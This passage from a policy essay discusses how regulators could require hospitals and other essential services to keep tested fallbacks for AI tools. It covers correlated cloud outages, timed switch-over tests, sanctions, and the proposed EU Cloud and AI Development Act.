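The second sentence defines when an outage ends. The regulator would need the power to reject an operator's tolerable outage or quality standard as too lax, since the operator could otherwise comply by setting lenient ones. Suppliers need an excuse for lawful orders and serious dangers, but it should not extend to the operator, because its patients need the fallback whatever causes the interruption.

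Specific measures are still worth requiring where they are easy to comply with and an outcome requirement cannot replace them. Examples include notice before a model is retired and a map of suppliers.

### Proof and sanctions

An organisation can declare that it complies, have an auditor verify it, or demonstrate it in a test. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation on computing capacity and dependence on foreign suppliers, uses the first two methods. Cloud providers would assess themselves for the lowest of four assurance levels and need an independent audit, reviewed every year, for the other three. The proposal would bar auditors that had sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and would prohibit fees that depend on the result.

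Those safeguards suit facts that an auditor can verify from records, such as where a company stores data. A recovery plan can look sound on paper and still fail, so test results are better evidence of continuity. Regulators could accept written results from most deployers and send observers to designated suppliers' tests.

The law should penalise failures to prepare, such as skipping a test, reporting a false result or ignoring a known fault. A fine for every outage would punish bad luck as well as negligence. Fines based on turnover suit large suppliers. For a public hospital, an order to fix the problem by a set date, with the result published, would be better, because a fine would take money from patient care. The proposed Act would also let customers claim compensation for losses caused when a cloud provider breaches the Act's rules on assurance levels. A continuity law could include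 a similar right, with less compensation for customers that had skipped their own tests.

### Three designs compared

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New tier in the AI Act for AI on which essential services depend | One rule for the EU, with the AI Office already in place | Would not bind the clouds and data centres underneath |
| Designation of critical suppliers in every sector | Regulators can look for shared points of failure | Needs reliable data on who depends on whom |
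| Duties on deployers alone | Works even if the supplier is abroad or bankrupt | Nobody checks whether deployers have all chosen the same fallback |

The designs would affect the small company that supplies speech-to-text software to 400 hospitals very differently. A new tier in the AI Act could require the company to plan for recovery, but it would impose no duty on the company's cloud host if the host failed. The tier would also give "systemic risk" a second meaning in the Act, where the first already causes confusion.

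Designation would allow a regulator to question both the company and its host. It could also burden a firm of thirty people heavily, especially if several regulators designated it separately. Amazon told the Commons committee that it already answers to four regulators. The law should therefore give each supplier one lead regulator and require the others to accept the same evidence.

If duties applied only to the hospitals, each would arrange its own fallback. Suppose 300 of them chose the same second supplier, which had room for only 50 new customers at short notice. The other 250 would have no service, and no hospital could have discovered this by testing on its own.

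Deployer duties should still come first, because they work whatever causes an interruption and existing regulators can enforce them. They would also produce the data that designation needs. Regulators could then designate the suppliers whose failure would leave many services exposed. A new tier in the AI Act would add the least to this combination.

### Why two suppliers may be little better than one

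A supplier that is down 0.1% of the time is down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. If a hospital can use either of two such suppliers, and their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.1% of 0.1% of the month, or about 2.6 seconds.

If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud that both use, the two suppliers go down together for 21.6 minutes a month. Their other outages are independent and overlap for less than a second a month, so the second supplier only halves the hospital's downtime.

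| Share of each supplier's downtime that comes from the shared cloud | Time both are down in a month |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 seconds |
| 1% | 28 seconds |
| 10% | 4.4 minutes |
| 50% | 21.6 minutes |
| All | 43.2 minutes |

Even a 1% share makes the result eleven times worse. Adding a third supplier on the same cloud would barely change the 21.6 minutes, but moving one of the two suppliers to an equally reliable, unrelated cloud would return it to 2.6 seconds.

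The table's figures also depend on the hospital switching suppliers instantly. If the month's downtime comes in one outage and staff take 20 minutes to switch, the hospital is without service for 20 minutes even if the suppliers are fully independent.

A regulator therefore learns little from two contracts that each promise 99.9% availability. It should ask to see:

- a map of every component that both routes use, from power feeds to login systems;
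- both suppliers' outage logs, set to the same clock;
- proof that the second supplier has reserved enough capacity;
- the time that the last real switch took.

The logs can reveal a shared point of failure that nobody has mapped. Two independent suppliers with 0.1% downtime each should be down together for about a minute over two years, so a single shared hour strongly suggests a common cause. The same overlap is weaker evidence if the suppliers are less reliable. For example, Claude and Grok were both failing for 2 hours 46 minutes on 3 September 2026. Independent services would take over 300 years on average to accumulate that much overlap at 0.1% downtime, but about three years at 1%. A log with no overlap is less conclusive, because a shared component may not have failed yet.

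### A timed switch to the fallback

A useful test takes the AI away and measures how long the organisation needs to produce acceptable work without it. Suppose a hospital can tolerate four hours without its letter-drafting tool. Staff know a test is coming that month but not when. On a busy weekday, testers cut one department's access to the whole cloud region that the tool uses, rather than to the tool alone, in case the fallback depends on that region too. A senior doctor can end the test at any time.

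| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Testers cut the connection |
| 10:12 | A clerk reports that letters have stopped |
| 10:40 | The duty manager decides to switch |
| 11:25 | The fallback produces its first letter |
| 12:10 | Doctors confirm that a sample of letters meets the agreed standard |

The technical switch took 45 minutes, but the department had no usable service for 2 hours 10 minutes. The hospital passed the test, but it would have failed if the limit had been two hours. The easiest improvement is probably to shorten the 28 minutes before the manager decided, which the hospital could do by writing down who may order a switch and when.

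Doctors cannot check quality thoroughly during a live test, so most of the checking has to happen beforehand. The hospital can run old consultation notes through both systems and have doctors mark the letters without knowing which system wrote them. They should count dangerous errors, such as a missing dose change, separately from clumsy phrasing. If doctors find no dangerous errors in 200 letters, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. If they find none in 600, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

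The test should also show how long the fallback can last. If the hospital sends 300 letters a day and each takes ten minutes to write by hand, it needs 50 staff hours a day. If it can free only 20 hours, staff will write 120 letters and the backlog will grow by 180 a day. That might be tolerable for a day but not for the eighteen days that Anthropic's models were unavailable in June 2026. Testers should then reconnect the tool and check that the records made in the meantime reach the main system.

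Hospitals should test at least once a year, and again when the model, cloud or fallback changes. A designated supplier should also run joint tests in which many customers switch at once, as Google's London customers did in October 2026.

The switch should not depend on a warning from the supplier. Business Quarter reports that under the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the Lords are due to consider again on 7 December, providers would have up to 72 hours to submit a full incident report. They would identify and notify affected customers after that, and this hospital needs to switch far sooner. Staff may also distrust a warning. In a survey for Exclaimer, a company that sells email services, 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. The hospital and its supplier should agree in advance how to verify warnings, and practise doing so.

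### Signs of compliance on paper only

An inspector should be suspicious if:

- the recovery time in the plan matches the supplier's contract exactly, and nobody has measured it;
- every test has succeeded, or has taken place on a quiet Sunday;
- the test report counts the answers that the fallback gave but not how many were right;
- the organisation has a contract with a second supplier but no working accounts, adapted prompts or reserved capacity;
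- the plan names a model version that the provider has retired, or staff who have left;
- faults from the last test have no owner and no date for repair.

A failed test followed by a repair is better evidence that a continuity duty works than an unbroken run of passes is. Regulators should therefore not penalise a failure that an organisation reports honestly and fixes. If they do, organisations will design tests they cannot fail.

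### The proposal to cap a provider's customers

Sir Gavin Williamson and other MPs wanted to limit dependence directly. Their Amendment 10 to the bill would have capped how many customers a managed service provider could have in one sector. The cap was the number at which an incident would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. A provider already above it would have had to shed customers, by terminating contracts if necessary. The shadow minister said the cap could interfere with customer choice and cut smaller organisations off from scarce cybersecurity expertise. The committee approved the clause without the amendment.

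A more basic problem with the amendment was that a cap spreads outages across suppliers without reducing total downtime. If each of 400 hospitals loses 43.2 minutes a month, the total is 17,280 hospital-minutes, whether they share one supplier or use four. Spreading outages is still valuable, because a region copes better with 100 hospitals losing service at once than with 400. But if all four suppliers rent from the same cloud, its failure cuts off service to all 400 hospitals.

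Terminating contracts would also cause the kind of interruption the bill is meant to prevent. Some displaced customers would probably move to small providers, which the bill's ordinary security duties do not cover. A better rule would make the threshold trigger stricter testing, and let regulators block new contracts only if a provider repeatedly failed.

### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would require

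The EU's proposal instead uses public purchasing to reduce dependence on foreign clouds. According to the European Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, governments would have to identify the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order. They would decide which of the upper three assurance levels each activity needs, based partly on the risk of service disruption. They would also have to consider using several suppliers. An activity that had to move to another cloud would have at most 12 months to do so. Public bodies could depart from the rules where no adequate alternative exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

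The upper levels mainly address foreign control. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that level 4 excludes control by a non-EU country, keeps sensitive data in the EU and requires effective control over critical software and supply chains. Level 3 allows exceptions for countries the Commission has recognised. To qualify, a country must have no measures that could compel a cloud provider to disrupt its service. The Commission published that condition nine days before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The United States would probably struggle to meet it now.

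These rules would protect a hospital better against a foreign order than against a power cut. Two European clouds in the same building could both have a high assurance level and still fail together. The parts of the proposal on risk assessment and purchasing do not define a tolerable outage or require fallbacks to be tested.

Article 31 could do more for continuity. Private operators in highly critical sectors, such as energy companies, could choose to carry out similar assessments. Where justified, the Commission could make the assessments compulsory and specify measures to reduce the risks, which might include a tested fallback. Companies could challenge a very broad measure by arguing that such a choice belongs in the law itself.

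The Act is still a proposal. Members of the European Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, reports that several EU organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The members preparing Parliament's position had produced their draft by 24 November, according to heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026). Because the text may still change, the article numbers are worth checking against the latest version.

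### Cost, competition and scarce computing capacity

Nobody has a good estimate of what a continuity duty would cost. In its impact assessment, the British government could not estimate how many small firms regulators would designate as critical suppliers, or what their security measures would cost. It also assumed that contract lawyers would cost £34 an hour, while one MP put the market rate at £300 to £500. Service failures can also do great harm. The Synnovis attack cost an estimated £30 million or more and was linked to the death of a patient who had waited a long time for blood test results.

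Whether a fallback is worth its price depends on the use. Suppose one costs a hospital £60,000 a year and would prevent 80% of the £2 million loss from an outage. If the chance of such an outage is 5% a year, the fallback avoids £80,000 in losses a year on average. If the chance is 2%, it avoids only £32,000, and the hospital would need another reason to buy it, such as a risk of deaths that the £2 million doesn't include. The duty should therefore cover only functions whose loss would seriously harm people.

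As with wind-down funds, a duty that small suppliers struggle to meet would strengthen the companies that everyone already depends on. The shadow minister also feared that small firms would refuse to supply hospitals to avoid being designated by a regulator. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that even a law meant to reduce reliance on a few providers is more likely to preserve the status quo. The risk of strengthening dominant companies is the most serious objection to designation. Limiting a small firm's duties to its essential users and giving it standard test procedures would help, but would not remove its disadvantage. Duties on deployers could help smaller suppliers, because a hospital that needs a fallback on a different cloud has a reason to pay a smaller rival for one.

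A continuity law could also make deployers careless if they assume that the regulator or the supplier will deal with any outage. The law should state that a hospital without a working fallback cannot use its supplier's designation or compliance as a defence. Organisations that receive public help in an emergency should be billed for it afterwards if they had not tested a fallback.

The last difficulty is that spare capacity takes chips from other work while Europe is short of them. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, so the shortage will not end soon. But reserved chips can do other work until they are needed. If essential users account for 300 of a provider's 10,000 chips, the provider could use another 300 at a second site for training models or other work that isn't urgent, and interrupt that work when the first site fails. The drawbacks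 are then the delay to the interrupted work and the effort of keeping the essential model ready to load.

Several hospitals could also share a reserve. The proposed Act would create a federation through which public bodies could lend each other computing services at or below cost. If twenty hospitals use unrelated clouds that rarely fail together, a reserve large enough for five may be adequate, but if all twenty use the same cloud, the reserve has to be large enough for all of them.
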